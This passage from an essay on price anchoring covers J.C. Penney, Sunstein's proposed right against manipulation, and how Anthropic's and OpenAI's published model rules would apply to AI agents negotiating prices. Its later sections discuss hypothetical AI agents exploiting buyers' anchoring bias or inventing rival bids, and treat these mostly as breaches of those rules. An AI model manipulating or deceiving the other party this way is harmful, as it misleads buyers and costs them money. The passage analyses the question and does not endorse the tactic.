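J.C. Penney's experience offers some support for the argument that competition discourages sellers from giving up anchoring. In 2012 the company largely replaced its constant discounts from inflated prices with lower everyday prices, and its sales fell by about a quarter that year. It changed many other things at the same time, so dropping the inflated prices can't explain the whole decline. Still, a rival would have concluded that giving them up loses sales. Car dealers with no-haggle prices are evidence against the argument, since they compete by giving up the tactic.

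Hanson and Kysar wanted manufacturers to pay for the injuries their products cause, whatever the manufacturers knew. That remedy works less well for anchoring. A court can usually tell that someone has been injured, but to refund the car buyer's $700 it would need to know what she would have paid without the anchor.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated. He understands manipulation as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, and wants the law to begin with the worst cases, such as tricking people into paying for things without realising it. The usual objection is that such a right would also cover ordinary selling. The waxed car, the test drive and a price of $7,995 all rely on something other than careful reflection. If buyers could sue over each of them, sellers would face constant disputes about their motives,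 and the seller in case A could not easily prove that he had only been hopeful.

Starting with the worst cases answers much of this objection, but it probably leaves case B lawful, since the buyer knows what she is buying and what she is paying. A narrower rule could forbid firms from using a buyer's inexperience to set the opening price. It would not affect private sellers or hopeful dealers. It would also allow the fixed $12,000 in case F, but that seems an acceptable drawback for a rule that courts can apply.

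### What developers ask of their models

In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or that otherwise bypass their rational agency. Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for a principal, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests.

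Read literally, this rule is stricter than any of the laws above. It has no threshold of significant harm and isn't limited to traders, so it covers an agent working for a private seller. Claude would be exploiting a bias if it picked $12,000 because an unaware buyer would drift toward that figure. Inventing a rival bid would break the constitution's honesty rules, which forbid even white lies. Those rules are also stricter than the lawyers' convention, because an agent couldn't say "my client won't go below $9,000" if it knew he would take $7,000, though it could decline to reveal his limit.

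The constitution doesn't settle what Claude may ask for instead. An opening of $11,000 that allows for the discount buyers expect seems acceptable. The case is harder if the seller tells Claude to ask $12,000 without giving a reason, or because he has read about anchoring. Passing on a principal's offer is ordinary work for a negotiator, but Claude might know why the number is so high. Aggressive openings can't be entirely forbidden, since at least one buyer in Project Deal asked for them. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An agent in case E passes that test because it announces its anchor, though the anchor may still exploit a bias.

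The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, list uses of its models that OpenAI wants to prevent, including targeted or scaled manipulation and undermining human autonomy. An agent could target buyers by adjusting its opening price to each one's weaknesses, or work at scale by using the same opening on 100,000 of them. But someone still has to decide whether anchoring is manipulation. The more specific rules, against misleading people and steering them with psychological manipulation, mostly protect the *user*.

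The buyer's protection can therefore depend on how the agent reaches her. If she types into a chat window on a dealer's website, she is normally a user of the model, and the dealer is the business that has deployed it. Anthropic's constitution bars such a business from directing Claude to manipulate users psychologically against their own interests. If a private seller's personal agent emails her the same $12,000 figure, he is the user and she is only the other party. Anthropic still asks Claude to be honest with her, and OpenAI's rule against targeted or scaled manipulation could still apply, but she loses the protections written for users, even though the number and its effect on her are the same.

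These documents guide how the companies train their models. They don't entitle the buyer to get her $700 back, and a model may not follow them reliably. A firm can also train its own agent on an open model and ignore the documents.

### Rules borrowed from lawyers

Anthropic may be working on more detailed rules. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the company wants to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes, a subject it calls "negotiating norms". It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming ever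 more suspicious of it. Clubic reports that Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

Lawyers are an obvious model because they owe loyalty to one side and some honesty to the other. But copying their rules directly would weaken Anthropic's own in one respect, because lawyers may bluff about what a client will accept.

Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, notes that Anthropic's researchers also compare agents to stockbrokers. American brokers must seek the best available price for a client and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar requirements, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. This test would protect the seller more than the buyer, because an agent that understands its client perfectly can still open at $12,000 for the wrong reason.

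The Financial Times also reported an idea that could help both the seller and the buyer. The user would sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, which the agent could use to prove its authority. The seller's limit would have to stay private, but the buyer could see the rules. Before hearing any number, she would know whether the agent was allowed to choose one to influence her, and she could write down her own estimate first.
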